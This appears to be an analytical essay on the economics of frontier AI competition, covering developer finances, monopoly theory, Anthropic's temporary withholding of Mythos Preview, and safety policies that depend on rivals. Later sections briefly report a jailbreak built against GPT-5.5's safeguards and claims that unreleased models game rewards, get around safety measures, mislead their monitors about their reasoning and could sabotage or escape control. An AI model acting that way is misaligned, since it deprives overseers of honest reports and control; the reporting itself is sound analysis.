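A developer needs chips to build its models and to run them for customers. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training, $2.7 billion on running models for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Its revenue was about $4.5 billion. These estimates predate Anthropic's published accounts, and spending has risen steeply since. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's compute and infrastructure costs at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

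Businesses provide most of this revenue. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that 11,900 companies each bring Anthropic more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. OpenAI began with consumers, but its president says businesses now provide most of its revenue, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). In August, advertising in ChatGPT was on track to bring in only about $1 billion a year.

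Investors cover the rest, and OpenAI needs them far more than Anthropic does.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Cash flow | About −$45 billion expected for 2026 | About +$3.5 billion in the first half of 2026 |
| Latest fundraising | Seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion | Raised over $100 billion in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion |

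Anthropic's cash flow figure comes from Tully, and most of the other figures come from *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). The revenues are not fully comparable, because Anthropic's figure includes what customers buy through cloud companies, while OpenAI's excludes its partners' share of some such sales (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026).

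OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to about $105 billion in 2027, but still expects to use up another $40 billion in cash. Its annualised revenue, however, stayed at about $50 billion from September to the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). A company in this position can hardly keep its best product off the market.

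Anthropic has more freedom. It had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before it sold shares to the public in November. With no revenue, its cash and the proceeds of the share sale would cover roughly three years of costs at the third quarter's rate, or little more than a year if its costs quadrupled annually, as its compute spending has. It can't save much by using fewer chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts its total compute commitments at $895 billion. Tully found that, under seven contracts worth $630 billion, Anthropic must pay 70% of that sum whether or not it uses the capacity.

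Google can afford to wait much longer. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported a net profit of about $132 billion for 2025, most of it from advertising. Spending $20 billion a year on a model that earned nothing would use about 15% of that profit. But even Alphabet has limits, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

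Google also makes money when its competitors do well. According to *AI: Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic's draft prospectus listed $111 billion of computing from Google Cloud, $110 billion from Amazon and $31 billion from Microsoft. Much of what Anthropic earns from its models therefore goes to companies that build competing ones.

### When paying to keep a rival out is worth it

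The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery worked out when a monopolist would pay to stay a monopolist in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). In their model, a monopolist and a challenger bid for a patent on a competing product. If the monopolist wins, it keeps the whole market. If the challenger wins, the two companies compete. The monopolist will outbid the challenger if

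monopoly profit > the monopolist's profit under competition + the challenger's profit under competition

Suppose a leader earns $100 billion a year alone, and each company would earn $35 billion if they competed. Together they would earn only $70 billion, because competition lowers prices and customers keep the difference. Letting the challenger in would cost the leader $65 billion a year, while entering is worth only $35 billion a year to the challenger. The leader can therefore pay more for the patent than the challenger would and still be better off. It may do so even if it never uses the patent, because it is paying to prevent competition.

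The condition can fail if the challenger attracts new customers. A company selling a cheap model might mostly serve people who would never have paid for the leader's expensive one. Suppose the leader would earn $100 billion alone but $60 billion if the challenger entered, and the challenger would earn $50 billion. The leader would pay at most $40 billion to keep the challenger out, and the challenger would outbid it.

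The cost also rises with the number of challengers. In the first example, a leader that had to outbid three challengers would pay at least $105 billion a year, which is more than its monopoly profit. A patent avoids this problem because it keeps everyone out at once. AI has no single patent or ingredient that would do this, although a leader could try to buy up scarce chips. Competition law also generally forbids paying a competitor directly to stay out of a market.

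Monopolists may have less reason to innovate than newcomers. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a monopolist's new product partly replaces its own old one. If a leader already earns $60 billion a year and a better system would bring in $100 billion, building it adds only $40 billion, while a newcomer with no existing sales would gain the full $100 billion.

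In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the monopolist ignores this loss because someone is certain to get the patent, so its old profits will shrink unless it buys the patent itself. Jennifer Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983) instead assumes that nobody knows when the invention will come, and that spending more on research makes it likely to come sooner. A monopolist that spends more is therefore likely to end its current profits sooner. If the invention is drastic, meaning that whoever makes it takes all or nearly all of the market, the monopolist invests less than the challenger. With the numbers above, getting the invention a year earlier is worth $40 billion to the monopolist and $100 billion to the challenger.

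Reinganum's result favours challengers when an invention is drastic, as AGI could well be, but only if the leader has large profits to protect. Anthropic had an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so the result fits Google in 2022 better. Google researchers had described the transformer five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google had a very profitable search business that a chatbot might have damaged. Google also worried about chatbots giving false or offensive answers, so protecting its profits may not have been the main reason it moved slowly.

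The first company to sell AGI might earn enough to become cautious in this way. But if several rivals were only weeks behind, they would soon take those profits anyway, and the leader would have to replace its own product before they did. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's central business plan is for AI to build better AI, and it already tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

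### Why AI might tend toward monopoly

A leader might not need to pay anyone to stay out if AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025) that the economics of large AI models could push the market toward concentration. Developing a model takes an enormous investment, but the developer can then sell it to many customers and adapt it to many kinds of work.

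Anthropic's estimated costs for 2025 give an idea of how large this effect is. One company doing Anthropic's research and serving all its customers would spend $6.8 billion on compute. Two companies that each did the same amount of research and split the customers would spend $10.9 billion in total, or 60% more. Small companies are at an even greater disadvantage because they spend more on research relative to serving customers. Anthropic spent about $1.50 on research computing for each dollar it spent on serving customers. By Epoch AI's figures, the ratio was almost four to one at the Chinese developer MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025, and about 20 to one at Z.ai in the first half of the year.

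Data from users could strengthen the leader's position. A company with more customers sees more of the tasks on which its model fails, and can use them to train the next model. Korinek and Vipra worry that one company could come to dominate the market. They also worry about companies that own several stages of the business, such as chips, data centres, models and the products that use them.

Yet they describe competition among the leading developers as fierce. The cost of serving customers is one reason a monopoly has not formed. Every answer from a language model uses chips and electricity, whereas copying a word processor costs almost nothing. Epoch AI's figures indicate that Anthropic spent about 60 cents of each dollar of revenue in 2025 on running its models for customers. A second company has to pay for the research again, but it may spend little more than the leader would to serve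 the same customers.

The leader's investment also loses its value quickly. An AI developer has to pay for a new frontier model several times a year, whereas a railway company can use its track for decades. A rival railway would have to build its own line, but a follower in AI can start with the newest methods, many of which it can read about or copy. Customers can switch fairly easily, especially when they use several companies' models through the same software.

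Higher costs could still reduce the number of competitors. If spending on frontier compute keeps growing three- or fourfold a year, fewer companies will be able to afford it.

### How quickly prices fall

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest cost of reaching the same score over time on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Costs fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. At the initial rate, work that cost $100 would cost $34 after three months and little more than $1 after a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may be able to charge extra for a new capability only briefly, before competition and better technology drive the price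 down.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate, of five- to tenfold a year. Benchmarks may also exaggerate how much cheaper real work has become. One commenter on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that businesses also pay for failed attempts, software around the model and people to check its work, and expected those costs to fall more slowly. Another, Nils Lehr, suspected that prices had fallen partly because investors were covering the companies' losses. OpenAI's losses make this plausible, and its customers could face higher prices if investors stopped covering those losses.

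AI can get cheaper without a rival overtaking the leading developer. In Roodman and Bye's main example, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a difficult science test in January 2025 at a cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open-weight models are less of a threat than they seem, because the leading companies' models also keep getting cheaper at any given level of performance.

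A leader can therefore lose its advantage in an old capability and still earn more each year by selling new ones. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late August. Neither company could have earned its share of this by selling its 2025 models at 2025 prices. Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a home computer's graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, and concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability.

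If rivals kept up as they have so far, the first developer of AGI would charge high prices for a short period and then cut them rapidly. If nobody else could match its system, the developer would choose how fast to lower the price. The record since 2023 provides little evidence about that case, because no company has been so far ahead for long.

### New and returning competitors

Anthropic, founded in 2021, was a late entrant, and its annualised revenue was only about $1 billion at the start of 2025. By summer 2026 it had reached $65 billion, overtaking OpenAI's $40 billion or more. OpenAI had the best-known product in the industry and far more users, but it could not keep a smaller company from taking most of the business market.

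Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Moonshot started the same year. Both have come within about three months of the frontier. Meta caught up with the leading developers in 2024 and then fell behind. In 2025 it paid about $14 billion for a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI, whose founder joined Meta to lead its new Superintelligence Lab. Amazon was already selling other developers' models through its cloud business when it entered.

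These companies have different reasons to stay in the market, which makes them hard to drive out. Meta and Amazon can pay for AI with money from their other businesses. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also sells computing power to Anthropic, so it can earn money from AI even in a year when its own models are not among the best. Parekh reports that SpaceX's AI business drove its first profit as a public company.

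A leader could try to force weaker companies out by cutting its prices below their costs. This would hurt a company that depended on sales revenue, but many of the leader's rivals don't. MiniMax spent $314 million in the first nine months of 2025 and had revenue of $53 million. Z.ai spent $312 million in the first half of that year and had revenue of $27 million. Both then raised money by selling shares to the public. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much revenue from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A price war would therefore reduce the leader's revenue much more than theirs.

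Newcomers can still find computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most computing power together probably use less than half of the world's supply. Much of the rest is in data centres whose owners rent it out, though a newcomer might have to outbid existing customers.

Meta and Amazon had entered the market, but by November 2026 neither had overtaken Anthropic and OpenAI. The newcomers of 2023 also started when Anthropic was spending less on compute in a year than it spent every few days in autumn 2026, so a new company with no other business would find it much harder to catch up now. The leader's most dangerous future competitors are probably existing companies.

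### Keeping the best model inside for six months

A leader could respond by keeping its best model for its own research. An example with invented numbers shows what this would cost. Suppose a company has finished a new model that would add $2 billion a month to its sales. Serving it to customers would use $1 billion a month of chips that the company has already agreed to pay for. The company spends another $2 billion a month on chips for research.

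If the company holds the model back, it gives up $12 billion in sales over six months, and can move the unused chips to research. To estimate what the extra chips are worth, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

The company now has 50% more research compute and the same labour. Since 1.5^0.45 is about 1.2, its research goes 20% faster, so six months of work produce 7.2 months of progress, a gain of 1.2 months.

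The new model may greatly help the company's own researchers, but they could use it just as well if customers had it too. Withholding it also stops rivals from using it for their research or copying its answers. If access would have made rivals 10% faster, they lose 0.6 months of progress over the six months, which brings the total gain in the company's lead to 1.8 months.

The company could get most of this for less money by releasing the model and renting another $1 billion of chips a month for research. It would gain the same 1.2 months for $6 billion. Holding the model back costs $6 billion more, and the extra money buys only the 0.6-month delay to rivals. Renting is an option only if someone has spare chips. Anthropic did get $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, but the expense pushed it into a loss, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before.

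Now suppose a rival releases an equally good model at the end of month two. The company's new model would add only $1 billion a month, because the two companies would split the customers and compete on price. But customers also start to leave the company's older models for the rival's new one, which costs the company another $1 billion a month. Holding back for the remaining four months therefore still costs $8 billion, and it no longer slows other developers, since they can use or copy the rival's model. The company should release its model, because holding back gains it only 0.8 months of extra research, which it could get for $4 billion by renting chips.

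Month two is a realistic date for this to happen, since the typical top model has held first place for only about seven weeks.

AGI would make research a better use of the chips. If AI did all the research, more chips would provide more labour as well as more experiments. With 50% more of both, research would go 50% faster, and the company would gain three months instead of 1.2. Rivals would also lose more by being denied the model. But a system that could do nearly any office job would probably add far more than $2 billion a month to sales, so each month of secrecy would cost more. Once a rival released an equal system, renting extra chips would again be the cheaper way to speed up research, provided the company could still find them.

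## Holding the best model back

In spring 2026, Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking to sell to the public. It held the model back for nine weeks, then released a similar one with safeguards. Three weeks into that period, British government testers reported that a model OpenAI was already selling did about as well on their hacking tests. Later evidence put Mythos Preview further ahead, but mainly in one skill and only by a few months.

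### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, along with up to $100 million in usage credits. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a model as good. Anthropic did not plan to put it on general sale. It hoped to sell models of similar ability later, once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

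The launch partners included Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all build their own AI models. Anthropic was therefore trying to keep the model from attackers more than from competitors. But the restriction also made the model harder for rivals to distil or use in their own research, so the episode is a useful test of how long a leader can remain the only developer with a new capability.

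### How close GPT-5.5 came

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured hacking ability in two main ways. In the first, a model had to break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In the second, it had to attack a whole simulated network. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

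Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

On 30 April AISI published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on the expert tasks, within the margin of error, and finished the simulation in 2 of 10 attempts. Customers could already use GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better, as it reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

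| AISI test | Mythos Preview, first version | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert tasks | 68.6% | No comparable figure | 71.4% |
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Not completed | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |

AISI's figures vary a little. It first reported 73% for Mythos Preview on the expert tasks, and it later credited GPT-5.5 with three successes on The Last Ones instead of two. With so few attempts, small differences mean little. Two models that each had a 45% chance of succeeding on any attempt would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version's three successes on Cooling Tower, which no other model had finished, make a real advantage more likely.

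Estimates that combine many tests also differ. *How good is Mythos?*, from the newsletter Point Estimate, pooled the public results available in early May. It put Mythos Preview less than a month ahead of the existing trend in hacking ability and GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead. GPT-5.5 was also four to five times cheaper per token. The analysis predates AISI's results for the newer version.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reached a different conclusion in June, using about fifteen benchmarks. It put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI explained that some early comparisons had used an older version of Mythos Preview, and others had used tests on which both models already scored near the maximum.

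Epoch AI's estimate is probably the better one, since it covers the version Anthropic gave its partners and includes harder tests. It implies Mythos Preview was roughly four months of ordinary progress ahead of GPT-5.5. But most of those benchmarks measure how well a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI found it much less clear that Mythos Preview was a big advance at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, got only one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model.

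A four-month lead in one skill may also matter less to attackers than it seems, because they can try again. If each attempt has the same chance of success, a model that succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts needs five attempts on average, and one that succeeds in 6 of 10 needs fewer than two. On an undefended network like AISI's, an attacker with the weaker model mainly needs more time and money. The stronger model would have a bigger advantage on a network with active defenders, where each failed attempt might set off an alarm.

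Rivals' safeguards mattered too. In only six hours, AISI's researchers developed a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that worked on every malicious request OpenAI gave them. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. Some sceptics took the lack of a cyber catastrophe after GPT-5.5's launch as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that GPT-5.5 was not as good at exploiting flaws as the first comparison suggested.

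### What the partners did with the time

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's first update on the project. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

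The partners might have found many of these flaws with other models. Epoch AI notes that spending on the search rose sharply at the same time, and that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. For a time, the restriction meant that the partners had Mythos Preview and most attackers did not, though the unauthorised group described earlier got access on the first day.

How much the partners could do with this time depended on how fast people could repair software. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. By 22 May, it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

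People who find software flaws usually give maintainers 90 days to fix them before making them public. Anthropic restricted its model for 63 days, so even maintainers who kept to the normal schedule might not have finished by then. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards. Anthropic could delay its own model, but its competitors' releases would still limit the time available for repairs.

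### Releasing the model without its hacking skills

In the same post, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later, on 9 June, it put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and said the model's safeguards were robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that this was less than three months after Anthropic considered the first such model too disruptive for the public.

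A week is short, though testing had begun well before the launch. Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly any request, but AISI had made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic said its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, even if this meant blocking many harmless requests. It did not give competition as the reason for the hurry, but GPT-5.5 had been on sale for weeks.

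Anthropic sold customers most of its model's new abilities while keeping the hacking skills restricted. Claude Fable 5 passes requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reserved Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of these safeguards removed, for vetted partners. Fable 5 cost less than half as much per token as Mythos Preview. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that a US export control order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for about two weeks.

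OpenAI also limited its most permissive hacking models to vetted users. Later in June it updated one of them, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The updated model scored 85.6% on the CyberGym benchmark, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*. Epoch AI suspected that CyberGym was already so easy that it couldn't distinguish between the best models, so the higher score does not show that OpenAI had moved ahead. But Anthropic was no longer the only company offering selected defenders a roughly similar model.

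The first developer of AGI could try the same approach, selling most of what its system can do while withholding the most dangerous skills. This works best for skills that a classifier can recognise, such as attacking a bank's network. It works much less well for AI research, because a rival's requests look like anyone else's. The company would therefore find it easier to stop ordinary customers from using AGI to hack than to stop rivals from using it to catch up.

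The restriction may also have cost Anthropic less income than it appears. The Decoder raises the possibility that Anthropic limited access partly because it was short of chips. When it released Fable 5, Anthropic included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and said that a longer period would depend on capacity. If Anthropic could not have served everyone in April anyway, it lost less by waiting, and the case is weaker evidence of how long a company with spare chips would hold back its best model.

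### Models that might never go on sale

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that, by November, many employees at both companies did not believe their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

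The sources said that reinforcement learning can teach models to get high scores by cheating, including by getting around safety measures, and that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give the people monitoring them a false account of it. Some employees thought engineers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff were also debating whether to take a middle course and keep future frontier models for internal use only.

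OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more work on security.

These accounts are anonymous, and Mills does not say how many employees hold each view. But Anthropic's objection to internal-only models is strong. A model inside the company can help write its successor's code and test whether that successor is safe, which puts it in a good position to sabotage either job. According to Mills, unreleased models had already caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

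Keeping a model internal stops outsiders from asking it for help with a weapon. It also denies rivals the model while the leader keeps using it for research. A policy that staff support as a safety measure could therefore look to a rival like an attempt to extend the lead in secret, and the rival would have difficulty telling which it was.

The leader would also have to earn money some other way. Mills describes one way companies could do this, by using their best models to make finished products for business, science and mathematics without giving customers direct access to the models. A drug company, for example, might buy a candidate drug instead of access to the model that designed it. Customers would have less opportunity to misuse the model, and rivals would have much less to copy. This arrangement would not stop a rival from selling access to a similar model of its own.

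### Safety rules that depend on what rivals do

Several developers have published frameworks that describe what they will do before they train or release more dangerous models. The original version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, according to PC Gamer. Anthropic dropped this commitment in a new version on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced Mythos Preview.

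According to Semafor, one executive told *TIME* that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. The company wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

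The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate AI research, for example, it recommends that the industry have security against leading state agencies, roughly RAND's level 4. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research and a system that logs and analyses all critical work on its models. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone, but will try to follow them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too.

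GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. Anthropic also promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same. Mowshowitz was more critical, concluding in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had basically given up on hard barriers to releasing models. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, but a rival cannot rely on this as it might have relied on a firm commitment.

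Other frameworks have gone further and allowed a company to weaken its safeguards because of a competitor. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. In April 2025 OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

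The argument for such a clause is that a second dangerous model may add hardly anything to what attackers can already do with a rival's. This argument is much weaker when the danger comes from the AI system itself. If two systems each have an independent 5% chance of escaping their developers' control, the chance that at least one escapes is 9.75%, so the second company nearly doubles the risk by going ahead.

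Clauses like these also give the least careful developer a lot of influence. If it releases a dangerous model, others may feel entitled to relax their rules, even if the leader wants everyone to hold back. Anthropic's conditional commitments are meant to have the opposite effect, since rivals that adopt strong protections give Anthropic a reason to adopt them too. But a company would have to know what its rivals were doing with their internal models, and as of December 2026 it mostly had to rely on what they told it.

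### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

A leader would not need to block a rival that had agreed to stop. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter (text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies) that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The two sides would agree on the details case by case. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

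OpenAI published new principles in April 2026. According to an article on Index.vn, they do not mention stepping aside. The article takes them to mean that OpenAI will put its competitiveness first if necessary. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) also finds that the company is less concerned with AGI than it was almost a decade ago. The omission does not formally cancel OpenAI's promise to step aside, but no leader should count on OpenAI keeping it.

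Even in its original form, the promise would have been hard to apply in late 2026. OpenAI would have had to judge that Anthropic was safety-conscious, shared its values and was likely to succeed first. The two companies' best public models were about equally capable, so each could reasonably expect to succeed first. If both had made the same promise, both could have kept competing without breaking it.

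Stopping would also have been hard for a company that depended so heavily on its investors. Even if it had joined forces with Anthropic, the promise would not have applied to Google, xAI or any of the Chinese developers, so the combined project would still have had rivals.

### What staff and investors can force

OpenAI's board came close to testing what happens when directors put another goal ahead of growth. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. A non-profit controlled OpenAI at the time, and its directors had no duty to maximise profits, so they formally had the power to dismiss Altman even if investors objected.

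Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them stood to make money from a planned sale of employees' shares, which the crisis had put in doubt. The press reported at the time that the board had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about merging the two companies, and he had declined. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors behind the dismissal had left the board.

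The dispute was about Altman's honesty with the board, and the directors never said they wanted to hold back a model. But a company that does want to could lose in the same way. Microsoft had the chips, the money and extensive rights to OpenAI's technology, so the employees could have continued much of the same work there. If the board had stood firm, it might have kept control of a company with almost no staff while a new competitor started with nearly all its researchers.

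The first developer of AGI would face the same threat if its managers decided to withhold the system and its staff disagreed. Employees could leave for a rival and take their knowledge of how to build it with them. Investors could also fund them to start again. The managers would be in a stronger position if departing staff could not get enough chips, or if AI did so much of the research that the company could manage without them.

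Staff can also push for caution. The employees Mills spoke to feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and some said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. If enough senior researchers refused to work on a release, they could delay it, especially while the company still depended on their expertise. But they would have to agree with each other. In 2023 nearly all staff wanted the same thing, whereas in 2026 some wanted to fix the models, some to keep them internal and others to stop training.

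Both companies have since changed how they are governed. OpenAI completed a financial restructuring in 2025, and its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote that this let it keep pushing the frontier. Anthropic has an independent trust that helps choose its directors, and in April 2026 it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The trust can use these powers to expose a weak safety case. But if it tried to keep a finished AGI off the market against the wishes of staff and shareholders, it would face much the same pressure as OpenAI's board did, with far more money at stake.

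## Controlling chips, memory and data centres

A leader could also try to slow rivals by limiting their access to compute. No AI developer controls enough of the chip supply chain to do this to the other leading American companies. The US government has limited Chinese companies' access since 2022. Many of them now have about a tenth as much compute as frontier companies, which may put them a few months to several years behind.

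### From lithography machines to data centres

AI chips are made with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. An AI developer has no use for such a machine unless it also builds a chip factory, and ASML has little reason to sell to just one customer. Intel, Samsung and TSMC helped pay for ASML's research in 2012, but ASML kept the results available to every chipmaker.

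TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. A developer could pay TSMC in advance for part of its capacity, but to shut out those companies it would have to outbid all of them and Apple.

Each AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. They also make ordinary memory for phones and computers, and every wafer they use for HBM leaves one fewer for those products.

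Nvidia sells its chips to almost every developer. Google designs its own, called TPUs, which helped it own more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google could keep its TPUs to itself, but rivals could still buy chips from Nvidia, AMD or Amazon.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A developer can keep everyone else out of a data centre by signing a long lease on it. But Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, and all five of those owners except Oracle build their own AI models. If Anthropic reached AGI first and tried to deny chips to its rivals, those rivals would include companies it rents chips from.

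### Making an input dearer for everyone

A leader can benefit from a shortage without buying up the whole supply. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can gain by making an input more expensive for everyone, itself included, if the increase hurts its rivals more. The rivals have to raise their prices, which lets the company raise its own.

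Suppose two developers sell the same service. For each task, the leader's model uses one unit of memory and the follower's uses two, and each developer has $4 of other costs. When memory costs $1 a unit, a task costs the leader $5 and the follower $6. The leader can charge just under $6 and make about $1 per task. If the price of memory doubles, the costs rise to $6 and $8, so the leader can charge just under $8 and make about $2 per task. Its total profit rises if it keeps more than half of its sales at the higher price.

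The leader gains even more if it signed a fixed-price contract before the shortage, since only the follower's costs rise. But if the follower's model needs less memory than the leader's, the shortage hurts the leader. Developers that have had to manage with few chips may well have the more economical models.

### Who the memory shortage hurt

OpenAI was big enough to affect the world price of memory. On 1 October 2025 it signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix that set a future production target of 900,000 memory wafers a month, up to 40% of world output according to press reports. The target was not a firm order, and OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to supply its own Stargate data centres.

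Memory became scarce in 2026, but OpenAI's main competitors do not seem to have run short. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs and supplies them, shipped twice as much TPU computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. TPUs also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Smaller AI developers without long-term contracts probably had more trouble getting memory, as did makers of cheap phones.

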